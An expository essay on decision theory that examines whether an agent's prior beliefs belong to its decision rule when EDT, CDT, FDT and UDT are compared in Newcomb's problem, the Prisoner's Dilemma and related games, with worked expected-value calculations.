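# Do an agent's beliefs belong to its decision procedure when decision theories are compared in games?

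## What is being compared when decision theories play games?

A decision theory is a general rule for choosing the best action, given an agent's beliefs, goals and observations. The main theories agree on most everyday choices but disagree when somebody has predicted the agent's choice in advance, or when a copy of the agent faces the same choice. One popular way to compare them is to write agents that follow the different rules, put them in the same game and count their winnings. But a rule needs beliefs before it can play, and the winnings depend on those beliefs as well as on the rule. So it matters whether the beliefs count as part of the player or as part of the description of the game.

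"Decision theory" can also mean a framework for representing beliefs and desires. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay on two mathematical frameworks, separates such frameworks from rules for choosing an action. Games between decision theories compare the rules. *Decision Theories*, a primer for readers of the forum LessWrong, describes such a rule as an algorithm that takes in knowledge and goals and outputs an action. The primer adds that the goals are often built into the algorithm instead of supplied as an input, as the aim of winning is in a chess program. One can also ask whether beliefs are part of the algorithm or an input to it.

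### Credences, expected utility and four theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses "credence" for a person's degree of confidence, so someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A prior is a credence held before the evidence comes in. *Bayes, Bayes' Theorem, Bayesian Approach to Philosophy of Science* explains that, strictly, a probability is prior relative to a particular piece of evidence. In contests between programs, "prior" usually means the probabilities an agent starts with, before it has observed anything.

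Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, which is dull, passing has utility 1 and failing has utility −8. If she has fun instead, passing has utility 5 and failing has utility −2. She believes she has a 0.9 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.2 chance if she does not. The expected utility of studying is then 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1, and that of not studying is 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, so she should study. The calculation uses the probabilities she believes, whether or not they are accurate. If she had believed that her chance of passing was 0.9 either way, the expected utility of not studying would have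 been 4.3, and by the same rule she should not have studied.

The theories disagree about which probabilities belong in that average.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the action, P(outcome | action). An EDT agent picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken.

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it would bring about. Anything the action cannot influence, such as a past coin toss, keeps the same probability under every option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts efficacy, which is producing a good outcome, with auspiciousness, which is producing a sign of one.

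Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function that other people or machines may also be computing or modelling. It asks which output would lead to the best result. When it imagines a different output, it also imagines that anyone who predicted the function correctly would have made a different prediction.

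Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In its later form, a UDT agent chooses a policy, which is a complete mapping from observations to actions. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected utility under the agent's prior. CDT and EDT agents revise their probabilities after an observation and then choose an action, whereas a UDT agent keeps evaluating policies by its prior and takes the action its chosen policy assigns to that observation.

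### Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed one-boxing.

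| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The money is already in the box or it is not, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. An EDT agent that trusts the predictor takes one, because one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full. An FDT agent with the same trust also takes one, because it reasons that if its choice were different, an accurate prediction of that choice would be different too.

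Philosophers have argued about this for over fifty years. Defenders of one-boxing point to the winnings. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* reports a reply from defenders of two-boxing, who note that people who fly business class are also richer than people who fly economy, though buying the ticket makes nobody rich. On this view, the one-boxers were lucky in the boxes they faced and then left $1,000 behind. Schwarz returns to the dispute in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he says the driving idea of FDT is a standard of rationality that judges a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent. Anyone who ranks theories by their scores has accepted something like that standard, at least for the purpose of the contest. A committed two-boxer may reject it, but the difficulty about beliefs arises even for those who accept it.

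The other stock example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two researchers, Flood and Dresher, tried out the game on a pair of colleagues in early 1950, a hundred rounds in succession, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* credits Albert Tucker with the story about prison sentences. In the one-shot version the players meet once. Each chooses, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

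| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The order of the payoffs makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the particular numbers do not matter much. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013), a lone defector does best, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and a lone cooperator does worst.

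Suppose the two players are identical deterministic agents that know they are identical. A CDT agent assigns some fixed probability c to the other's cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2c and defection 2c + 1, so both agents defect and get 1 each. An EDT agent reasons from its credence q that the two moves will match. Cooperation is then worth 2q and defection q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, so the agent cooperates if q is above 0.75, and two such agents get 2 each. FDT also favours cooperation with an exact copy, because a single function produces both moves. Soares and Fallenstein think it is also prudent to cooperate with an opponent who makes the same move 90% of the time, and an EDT agent with q = 0.9 expects 1.8 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting.

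### How a game can depend on a player's code

In most games of chance, the environment does not depend on how the player decides. A gambler with silly beliefs about a roulette wheel bets badly, but those beliefs don't change how the wheel turns. In Newcomb's problem and the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the environment contains something that tracks how the agent decides.

A decision procedure is a function that returns an action for each situation it is queried about. An agent program is a player's complete code, including everything it needs to produce its action. The dispute is over whether the decision procedure, like the agent program, contains the agent's beliefs.

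Yudkowsky and Soares allow the predictor to work from a mental model of the agent, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. In the simulation, which is the easiest case to follow, the predictor obtains the agent program, runs it on a description of the two boxes, and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty depending on the action the program outputs. Later the agent runs the same program on the same description. If neither run goes wrong, the two outputs match without any need for a signal between them, for the same reason that two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to 6288 + 1048.

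In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the opponent runs the same code as the agent, and neither predicts the other. An opponent with different code can read the agent's program and reason about it. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who uses a stock-trading agent's source code to work out whether it would pay if blackmailed, and decides on that basis whether to blackmail it. They also describe programmers who know the agent they built well enough to predict its move with 90% accuracy. Game theorists study a symmetrical arrangement, the program game, in which all players submit programs that can read one another. They look for program equilibria, which are sets of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one.

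Dai's post uses one model for these cases. The world is a program that calls the agent's program, S, as a subroutine. If S returns a different answer, every computation that calls S, or another program logically equivalent to S, runs differently from that point on.

But to predict an EDT agent's action by simulation, a predictor has to include the agent's probabilities, or at least some stand-in for them, because EDT uses them as weights in an average. Altair argues that EDT cannot return a decision without explicit probabilities in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, where the story includes almost no information about the opponent. The predictor therefore uses the agent's probabilities before the agent has done anything, and through the prediction they help determine what is in the box.

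### Two EDT agents and one predictor

Take two agents that both follow EDT, both want money and both face Newcomb's problem. They have made no observations that bear on the predictor, so each relies on its prior. Let p be an agent's credence that the predictor has guessed right, the same whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing then has an expected value of

p × 1,000,000,

and two-boxing an expected value of

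(1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Comparing the two expected payoffs, an EDT agent takes one box exactly when (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000, or when p is above 0.5005. The agent only needs to believe that the predictor is slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

The agent with p = 0.9, which we can call the trusting agent, values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, so it takes one box. The agent with p = 0.5, the doubting agent, values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, so it takes both boxes, which is the right choice given its own p.

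Suppose the predictor is in fact 99% accurate about each agent. The trusting agent finds the opaque box full 99 times in 100 and averages $990,000. The doubting agent finds it full only once in 100, so it averages $10,000 from the opaque box. It also takes $1,000 from the transparent box every time, which brings its average to $11,000. The two agents follow the same theory, but their average scores differ by $979,000.

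Both agents underestimate the predictor's accuracy in their priors, but the trusting agent's error doesn't lower its payoff, because every p above 0.5005 leads to the same choice.

The gap also upsets comparisons between theories. An FDT agent that ties the prediction to its own output with reliability p does the same sum as the EDT agent and has the same threshold. So does a UDT agent whose prior links its policy to the prediction in that way. A CDT agent two-boxes at any p. Against the 99% predictor the average winnings are:

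| | Prior p = 0.9 | Prior p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| UDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A trusting EDT agent beats a doubting FDT agent by $979,000. If they swap priors, the FDT agent wins by the same amount. If every agent has p = 0.5, all four theories tie, including CDT.

An agent's credences about its own actions can do this too. EDT evaluates an action by conditioning on the agent taking it, and an agent cannot condition on an action to which it gives probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit the observation to Spohn, note that an EDT agent certain from the start that it will two-box does two-box, whatever else it knows. They describe such an agent as "at the mercy of her priors". It could have accurate credences about the predictor and still average $11,000.

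### Beliefs as input, beliefs as code

So has the contest scored EDT, or EDT together with a prior?

On the reading *beliefs as input*, the problem supplies the beliefs and the contest tests only the rule that uses them. The basic reason, which Demski gives in *Coherent Care* (2026), is that it is "deeply unfair" to describe a decision problem incorrectly to an agent and then mark the agent down for its answer. Someone who tells an EDT agent that the predictor is no better than a coin toss has described a different problem, one in which two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise give each agent in their comparisons an accurate model of its situation. They remark that one could make an agent believe she is playing checkers when she is playing chess, but that this would reveal little about her skill at making decisions. By this standard the doubting agent used its number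 correctly, and the $979,000 was lost because the number was wrong.

On the reading *beliefs as code*, the prior is part of the agent program, so the contest judges it along with the rest of the program. One reason for this reading is that the predictor in the game responded to a complete program with 0.9 or 0.5 written into it, not to EDT itself, and would have had nothing to predict if the program had contained no number. Another is that a decision problem does not always supply the right number. In Dai's algorithm, the programs that matter to the agent are coded in. *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) lists what one must specify to have a UDT algorithm, including a function that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might run. Demski insists on correct descriptions, but he accepts that for UDT the prior has to come from the decision procedure, since the decision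 problem in his formal set-up does not provide one.

The two readings lead to different ways of scoring the game. A referee who treats beliefs as input would discard the doubting agent's result, set p to 0.99 and replay the game, after which both EDT agents average $990,000. A referee who treats beliefs as code would keep both results as the scores of two different players, and could not give EDT a single score without specifying a prior.

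## Where do the formal theories put an agent's beliefs?

The formal theories differ on whether an agent's prior is an argument of its decision rule or part of its code, and FDT has elements of both. A referee who wants to change the doubting agent's prior from 0.5 to 0.99 can pass in the new value if the prior is an argument, but has to write a new program if it is written into the code.

### EDT, CDT and FDT as functions

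Yudkowsky and Soares write the three theories as functions that take in an agent's picture of the world and return an action. P is a probability distribution over everything the agent considers relevant, x is what the agent has observed, and V is the utility of the outcome. An EDT agent computes

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

E is an expected value under P, and "argmaxₐ" picks the action a that makes it highest.

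A CDT agent needs a further argument, G, which is a graph with arrows from causes to effects:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

The "do" operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It sets the action to a, recalculates everything downstream of the action in G, and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem the prediction is not downstream of the action, so the box has the same chance of being full under both options.

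An FDT agent computes

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT("P", "G", "x") = a))

The agent's G now has arrows for logical dependence as well as for causes, and its P covers mathematical facts, such as the value of 6288 + 1048 and the output of the FDT formula at the agent's own P, G and x. The quotation marks (underlining in the original) show that FDT("P", "G", "x") is the name of a variable inside the agent's model. The agent sets that variable to each action in turn and sees what else changes. A model can contain a variable named after itself without circularity by using quining, a standard technique for writing programs that contain their own description. The agent needs only a name for the output at the start, and it finds the value by doing the calculation.

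In this notation, beliefs are input, so changing the doubting agent's 0.5 to 0.99 doesn't change the code. The code contains only the instruction to compare hypothetical scenarios and a method for constructing them. Everything else is input, including the agent's goals, because V is one of the variables in P.

The referee cannot pass in just any P, though. Agents usually have beliefs about what they will do, so P may have to include probabilities for the output of EDT(P, x). If the referee changes another number in P, the action may change, and P's probabilities for that output would then be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this difficulty but leave open how to construct a consistent starting P.

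G matters even more for an FDT agent. Without the arrow from the FDT variable to the prediction, the agent takes both boxes however reliable it thinks the predictor is. So whoever supplies G has already decided whether the prediction depends on the choice. There is a worked-out account of how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such account for logical arrows, so they require them as an input. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) recasts FDT as a version of CDT in which the agent chooses a decision rule instead of an act and uses logical instead of physical causation. This version has the same gap, because nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent could learn the logical causal relations it needs to know.

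### One variable for each set of beliefs

Suppose the trusting agent and the doubting agent use FDT instead of EDT, with distributions P90 and P50, named after their credences in the predictor. Then FDT(P90, G) is "one box" and FDT(P50, G) is "two boxes". These are separate mathematical facts, just as the values of 6288 + 1048 and 6288 + 1049 are.

When the trusting agent imagines a different choice, it changes the variable FDT("P90", "G"). The variable FDT("P50", "G") doesn't change unless an arrow in G connects the two. So although P is an input to the general rule, it also helps determine which function's output the agent thinks it is choosing. An FDT agent treats observations similarly. A CDT agent that observes y instead of x conditions its probabilities on y, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on a different variable, FDT("P", "G", "y").

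Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to the smoking lesion, a problem they credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smokers often die of lung cancer, but smoking does not cause the cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and it also gives 99% of them cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get it. An agent that cannot tell whether it has the lesion values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, since smoking does no harm. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. (Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the story feeds the EDT agent a false correlation, and they recommend that philosophers drop it.)

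To work out what their FDT agent, Fiona, does, they have to specify how the lesion affects her choice. They suppose that it determines her utility function, so that she values smoking at $1,000 with the lesion and at −$1 without it. Since utility is part of the distribution, there are two possible distributions, P_S with the lesion and P_R without it. Fiona therefore runs either FDT(P_S, G) or FDT(P_R, G), depending on whether she has the lesion, and she cannot tell by introspection which one she is running.

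Suppose she is in fact running FDT(P_S, G). Let r be her credence that she has the lesion, and t her credence that the other function would return "smoke". The values she calculates are

smoke: r × (10,000 + 1,000) + (1 − r) × (990,000 + t × 1,000)

refrain: r × 10,000 + (1 − r) × (990,000 + t × 1,000)

The 10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of the million, and the 990,000 is the expected value of a 99% chance. Smoking is worth r × 1,000 more than not smoking, so she smokes. The second halves of the two lines are identical because, if she has no lesion, the other function determines what her body does, and she holds that function's output fixed while she varies her own.

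The two functions use the same theory and the same graph but assign different values to a cigarette. Yudkowsky and Soares treat that difference as enough to make the functions separate, so that neither affects the other. The difference here is in goals, but the formula takes goals and credences together as a single input, so a difference in credences would also separate two functions.

### Imagining a different function

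FDT agents have to imagine an impossible case in which a fixed mathematical function returns a value it does not return. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, meant to avoid this. An FDT′ agent with function d calculates how much it would earn by using each of a list of other functions instead of d, and then imitates the best one.

They reject the variant because of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor studied d. If the agent imagines having another function f while the predictor still predicts d, the prediction no longer tracks the choice. To keep the prediction tied to the choice, the agent has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts it as if it behaved like f. But d does not behave like f, so the agent is again supposing something mathematically false.

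In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests another solution, which is to let the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem." That isn't impossible, since some possible agents do choose A. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed that the agent follows FDT, and he can find no stated reason for this.

His proposal would also change where an agent's beliefs fit in the theory. The agents who take one box include an FDT agent with p = 0.9, an EDT agent with p = 0.6 and a machine with no credences that always takes one box. If the agent supposes only that it belongs to this group, its prior no longer determines what it is supposing. But the agent then needs a way to decide which member of the group it would have been, and the answer could affect what it expects a predictor to have done.

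### Separate variables for theory and beliefs

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) represents an agent's decision theory and beliefs separately, with D for the decision theory the agent follows and M for its subjective model of the world. An agent with D = EDT and M = m chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on that act, according to m. CDT is defined the same way, but with the expected utility of an intervention instead of conditional expected utility.

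In Sjölander's version of Newcomb's problem, the prediction depends on D and on background factors such as age, sex and education, but not directly on M. So if the trusting and the doubting EDT agents have the same background, they have the same chance of finding the box full, although one takes one box and the other takes two. Unlike a predictor that runs the agent's code, this predictor can tell them apart only to the extent that a person's background indicates their beliefs.

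Sjölander scores a theory by the average utility people would get if the whole population were made to follow it. For Newcomb's problem, he assumes that the models people use are correct. With the usual sums in the boxes, CDT then beats EDT if switching everyone from EDT to CDT would raise the chance of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.001. This treats beliefs almost purely as an input, but Sjölander also allows a person's decision theory (D) to influence the model they use (M). He suggests that CDT agents may think harder about causal effects than EDT agents do, so a policy-maker who changes people's decision theory may also change their beliefs.

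Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, makes participants' beliefs part of the definition of the problem. Participants must believe that they know the set-up, including the predictor's accuracy, and must have evidence for this that they find satisfactory. Nothing else they know should change their credence, conditional on their choice, that the prediction is right. Neal allows a few participants to have delusional beliefs, but most must meet these conditions. An agent who doubts a 99% accurate predictor would be one of the exceptions.

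The information a predictor needs depends on how accurate it has to be. Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor could be built today from statistical patterns. That would be enough for Newcomb's problem, since an EDT agent one-boxes whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. Such a predictor would not need to learn a participant's credences. According to Neal, near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts, presumably including their beliefs about the predictor.

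### Dai's program S

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent has source code S, receives a single input string X, and has to choose an output string Y. X contains all the agent's memories and sensory data. Its starting beliefs are in S.

In Dai's theory, an agent's code contains its beliefs in two forms. The programmer gives the agent, S, a list of programs that the universe might be and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. Dai says that if the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, they can be split into a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each. The weight on a possible world is thus part of the description of the agent's preferences. A Bayesian would call this weight the world's prior probability, and one could also read it as how much the agent cares about that world, but it is in the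 code under either reading.

S also needs beliefs about logic. Even an agent that knows the text of a world-program may be unable to work out how the program would run if S returned Y. Dai gives it a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which takes each possible Y and returns a probability distribution P_Y over the ways all the world-programs might run. The agent then picks the Y with the highest value of

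Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

where E₁ is a complete run of the first program, E₂ of the second, and so on. Dai treats the subroutine as a stand-in, since how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics was an open problem. But two agents with the same worlds and the same weights could still choose differently if their intuitions differed, and a predictor that runs S runs the intuition as well. To change the doubting agent's credence in the predictor, the referee would have to edit S.

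Dai shows with an urn of five red and five white balls that S can behave like an agent that updates its probabilities, although it never explicitly does so. A world-program draws the balls one at a time. Before each draw, S gives a probability that the ball will be red, and the program scores the answer with a logarithmic rule that rewards accurate probabilities. Averaged over all the orders of drawing, the best policy is to answer with the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, S answers 0.5, then 4/9 after a red ball and 3/8 after another. S chooses these outputs because they score well, though an onlooker would take them for the credences of an ordinary Bayesian. The assumptions behind them are in the list of worlds and their weights.

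### Axioms in place of a prior

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT without probabilities. It takes two arguments, descriptions of the environment E and of the agent's algorithm A. It has a list of possible outcomes, sorted from best to worst, and a list of policies. For each outcome, starting with the best, it goes through the policies and looks for a proof that if A returns this policy, E yields this outcome. It returns the first policy for which it finds a proof. If it never finds one, it returns the first policy in alphabetical order.

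In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent first searches for a proof that either policy yields 3, which a player gets only by defecting against a cooperator. Copies make the same move, so no such proof exists. The agent then searches for a proof that a policy yields 2, finds one for cooperating, and cooperates.

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms play the same role as P and G in the FDT formula, since they determine what the agent takes to follow from a policy. The agent receives the environment as an argument, but the axioms are part of its search procedure. Changing the axioms therefore changes the program, and what such programs can guarantee depends on the axioms.

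Unlike a prior, a proof search of this kind can't handle chance. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem errs at random 1% of the time, neither choice provably leads to any particular sum. The agent would then take one box only because "one" comes before "two" alphabetically. The search also requires an oracle that determines whether a proof exists, so Soares and Fallenstein offer it as a definition of the best policy rather than a procedure to run.

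The search can also go wrong when A is some other program. Suppose A always returns "Low", and the policies High, Medium and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The axioms prove that A does not return "Medium". Anything follows from a false assumption, so they also prove that if A returns "Medium", the payoff is 3. The search may then pick Medium as the best policy, although High has a higher payoff. This cannot happen if A is the searching program itself. If the axioms proved that the program does not return some policy, the search would return that policy, contradicting the proof. So the guarantee applies to a complete program, axioms included, that reasons about its own code.

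### Near-copies with slightly different priors

Suppose two FDT agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs. They have the same code and utilities, but one starts with a credence of 0.90 that it will rain tomorrow and the other with 0.91. The rain has nothing to do with the game. If the two were exact copies, they would cooperate and get 2 each.

When the variables' names include the probability distributions, these agents have two different decision functions. If G has no arrow between those functions, each agent holds the other's move fixed and defects, as a CDT agent would. Each then gets 1 instead of 2, because their probabilities for the weather differ by 0.01.

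FDT's defenders do not want this result. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) say the twin in their Prisoner's Dilemma need only be running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. They also say that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the two outputs should still vary together. They say this even though they think of agents as instances of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities", which might suggest that any difference in credence makes a different agent. For the outputs of near-copies to vary together, G needs an arrow between them. Soares and Levinstein say there is as yet no full theory of similarity between functions, and nobody has said how to work out the arrow's strength.

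The strength of the link between the two players' moves is easy to find when the opponent's program refers to the agent with a known error rate. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent that does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Cooperation becomes the better choice above 75%, so the agent should cooperate. A near-copy, however, doesn't refer to the agent and works out its move from its own prior. Soares and Fallenstein leave open how a supposition about one algorithm should affect others that merely correlate with it. They point out that even an exact copy might go unrecognised if it were written in another programming language.

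One could leave the prior out of the supposition and have the agent ask what would happen if FDT in general recommended cooperating. Schwarz reads the theory this way and thinks it gives strange advice. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, and he has reason to think his father followed FDT and faced the same choice. If FDT advised against children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT tells him to have them. If the variable's name includes P and G, this argument works only if the father shared the son's model of the world or G has an arrow between their decisions. The broad reading helps the two agents who disagree about rain, but it extends an agent's choice to everyone who has followed FDT in the same problem. It therefore requires a criterion for when people with different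 beliefs face the same problem.

Suppose FDT returns different answers for two problems, and an agent imagines a change in the first answer. Schwarz also asks whether the agent may assume that the second answer is unchanged. This is also the question of whether a choice carries over to a near-copy, since a near-copy is the same formula with a slightly different P. Schwarz says there are no good models for suppositions this general.

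Dai's post allows for partial matches, since its examples of logical relationships include a program that returns the same output as S on only some inputs. By that standard, EDT agents with p = 0.90 and p = 0.91 match in Newcomb's problem, where both take one box, even if they choose differently elsewhere. But to use the match, an agent has to consider what would happen if its own output were different. If the agent with 0.90 had returned "two boxes" because of an error in the comparison that both agents make, of (2p − 1) × 1,000,000 with 1,000, the agent with 0.91 would change its answer too. If the error were specific to 0.90, the other agent's answer would stay the same. Both suppositions are false arithmetic, and arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. Dai leaves such questions to the mathematical intuition. A proof-based agent concludes that its choice carries over as far as the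 axioms can prove it does, but it has no basis for an answer where there is no proof.

Perhaps carry-over is a matter of degree. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the example of somebody who is thinking of staying home on election day. Staying home makes it less likely, "logically speaking", that others will vote, and the effect is strongest for the people most like the non-voter. Somebody who wants those people's views represented therefore has a reason to vote. This seems a sensible way to treat the agents who disagree about rain, but with these payoffs an agent needs to know whether the chance of a match is above 0.75, and a ranking of agents by similarity is not enough to determine that.

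In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the similarity of two agents by how well their programs can be compressed together. If the programs differ in one number, for example, it is enough to write out one of them and note the change. The agents in the paper have a prior over whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself, and they predict their own actions as well as their observations. They reason much as EDT agents do, treating their actions as evidence about what similar agents will do, so they don't need to imagine that a false mathematical statement is true. The main prior in the paper, a Solomonoff prior, gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, and so favours universes whose inhabitants resemble one another. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior an agent's policy always carries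 some information about its environment.

So a tiny difference in priors need not break the link between two agents. But "some information" may fall well short of a 0.75 chance of a match, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. An agent can also be wrong about how similar it is to others. Meulemans and colleagues define one equilibrium in which each agent responds best to the similarities it believes in, and another in which it responds best to the real ones. Their convergence proof is for the first. In this framework, an agent's prior includes its beliefs about how much a small difference in priors matters, so two near-copies may disagree about that too. If one gives a 0.76 chance that their moves will match and the other gives 0.74, the first expects 1.52 from cooperating and 1.48 from defecting, and the second expects the reverse. The first cooperates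 and gets 0, while the second defects and gets 3.

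## Must the beliefs be true for a comparison to count?

The near-copies, which put the chance that their moves would match at 0.76 and 0.74, were both wrong, because one cooperated and the other defected. A referee who wanted them to have true beliefs might set both credences to 0, since their moves didn't match. Each player would then expect 3 from defecting and nothing from cooperating, so both would defect and their moves would match. If the referee sets both credences to 1, both players cooperate and the belief is true. The referee therefore needs beliefs that stay true when the players act on them, and correcting the beliefs to fit the last game doesn't guarantee this.

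### Demski's decision problems

Demski builds this requirement into the framework of *Coherent Care*. An agent's subjective state consists of its probabilities, its utilities, and any causal information its theory uses. A decision-point is a subjective state plus a set of available actions. A decision procedure takes a decision-point and returns one of the actions. The agent's current beliefs are therefore an input to the procedure, though a UDT procedure must also include its own prior.

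Philosophers often treat a decision-point as a complete decision problem, describing someone's beliefs and options and asking what that person should do. Demski calls this the advice stance. He prefers a design stance, which means asking what would happen if we put a given procedure into a given situation. In his framework, a decision problem takes a decision procedure and returns a world (a record of everything that happened) and a utility (the score). Chance may affect the result. The problem can query the procedure at any number of decision-points, including some that the agent never actually reaches, so a predictor can learn what the agent would do in a situation by querying the procedure there. But no part of the problem can read the procedure's source code.

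A referee can run a procedure in a problem many times and compare the probabilities in the agent's subjective states with how often the events happened. If the probabilities and frequencies agree, the problem is calibrated for that procedure. It may not be calibrated for another procedure, whose actions would lead to different worlds. Demski defines agreement in two ways.

*Observation calibration* applies when each query comes with an observation o and the agent responds without memory of earlier queries. It requires the agent's probability for a world w to equal P(w | o), where P is the distribution over worlds that results from using the agent's procedure. If o never occurs, the agent's probabilities are unconstrained.

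*Subjective-state calibration* requires that the probability a subjective state s assigns to w equal the frequency of w among the runs in which the problem queries the procedure with s. A predictor's queries count too, even if they describe a scene the agent never sees.

### Transparent Newcomb

The two definitions give different results in Transparent Newcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem with two see-through boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would leave the small box behind. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

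A CDT or EDT agent that sees a full large box takes both boxes, because it knows it is choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. An FDT agent reasons that if it were the kind of agent that takes both boxes when the large one is full, it would probably be looking at an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate its expected values. If we assume that the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty, leaving the small box when the large one is full is worth $990,010, and taking both is worth $11,000. A UDT agent reaches the same answer by comparing policies.

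In 100 typical runs, the large box is empty 99 times and full once for an agent that takes both boxes, and full 99 times and empty once for an agent that leaves the small box. Both agents can see whether the large box is full, so their beliefs about the boxes are right every time. The problem is therefore observation-calibrated for both agents, and under this definition a referee may compare their scores of $11,000 and $990,010.

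The problem fails the other test. To make its prediction, the predictor queries the procedure with a subjective state in which the agent is certain the large box is full. If the agent takes both boxes, this state occurs in all 100 runs, but the box is full in only one. Demski suggests that the predictor could instead use a state in which the large box merely appears to be full. The agent would then need calibrated credences about whether it is looking at a real box or is part of the predictor's calculation. Demski dislikes having to build in a rule for dividing credence between those possibilities, because philosophers disagree about what that rule should be.

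This change would help a CDT agent. Let m be its credence that it is in the predictor's calculation, and suppose it cares about the money the real agent collects. If it is in the calculation, leaving the small box raises the chance that the large box is full from 1% to 99%, which is worth about $980,000. If it is the real agent, leaving the small box costs $1,000. The agent therefore leaves the small box if m is above roughly 0.001. Its average score rises to $990,010, although its rule for choosing has not changed.

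Demski leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general. It allows a predictor to imagine scenes that never happen, and it favours UDT. But he thinks he could be persuaded that the two definitions are equally expressive. Until someone settles that, requiring beliefs to be true does not determine whether CDT loses $979,010 or nothing in this game.

### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion, where one lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, EDT agents' statistical beliefs are false if the whole population consists of such agents. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and agents believe that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have it. With the payoffs and cancer rates given earlier, an EDT agent expects $109,000 from smoking and $892,000 from abstaining, so it abstains. If everyone is an EDT agent, nobody smokes, and 50% of abstainers have the lesion,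 not the 10% they believe. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that the EDT agent's probability distribution "lies to her". To make it accurate, they would have to put her among people who decide in some other way, and keep her from knowing this or her own desires.

Demski makes the same complaint on behalf of CDT. In a population of CDT agents, everybody smokes, and 50% of smokers have the lesion instead of 90%. Agents who know they follow CDT must either disbelieve the statistics or believe that they don't apply to them.

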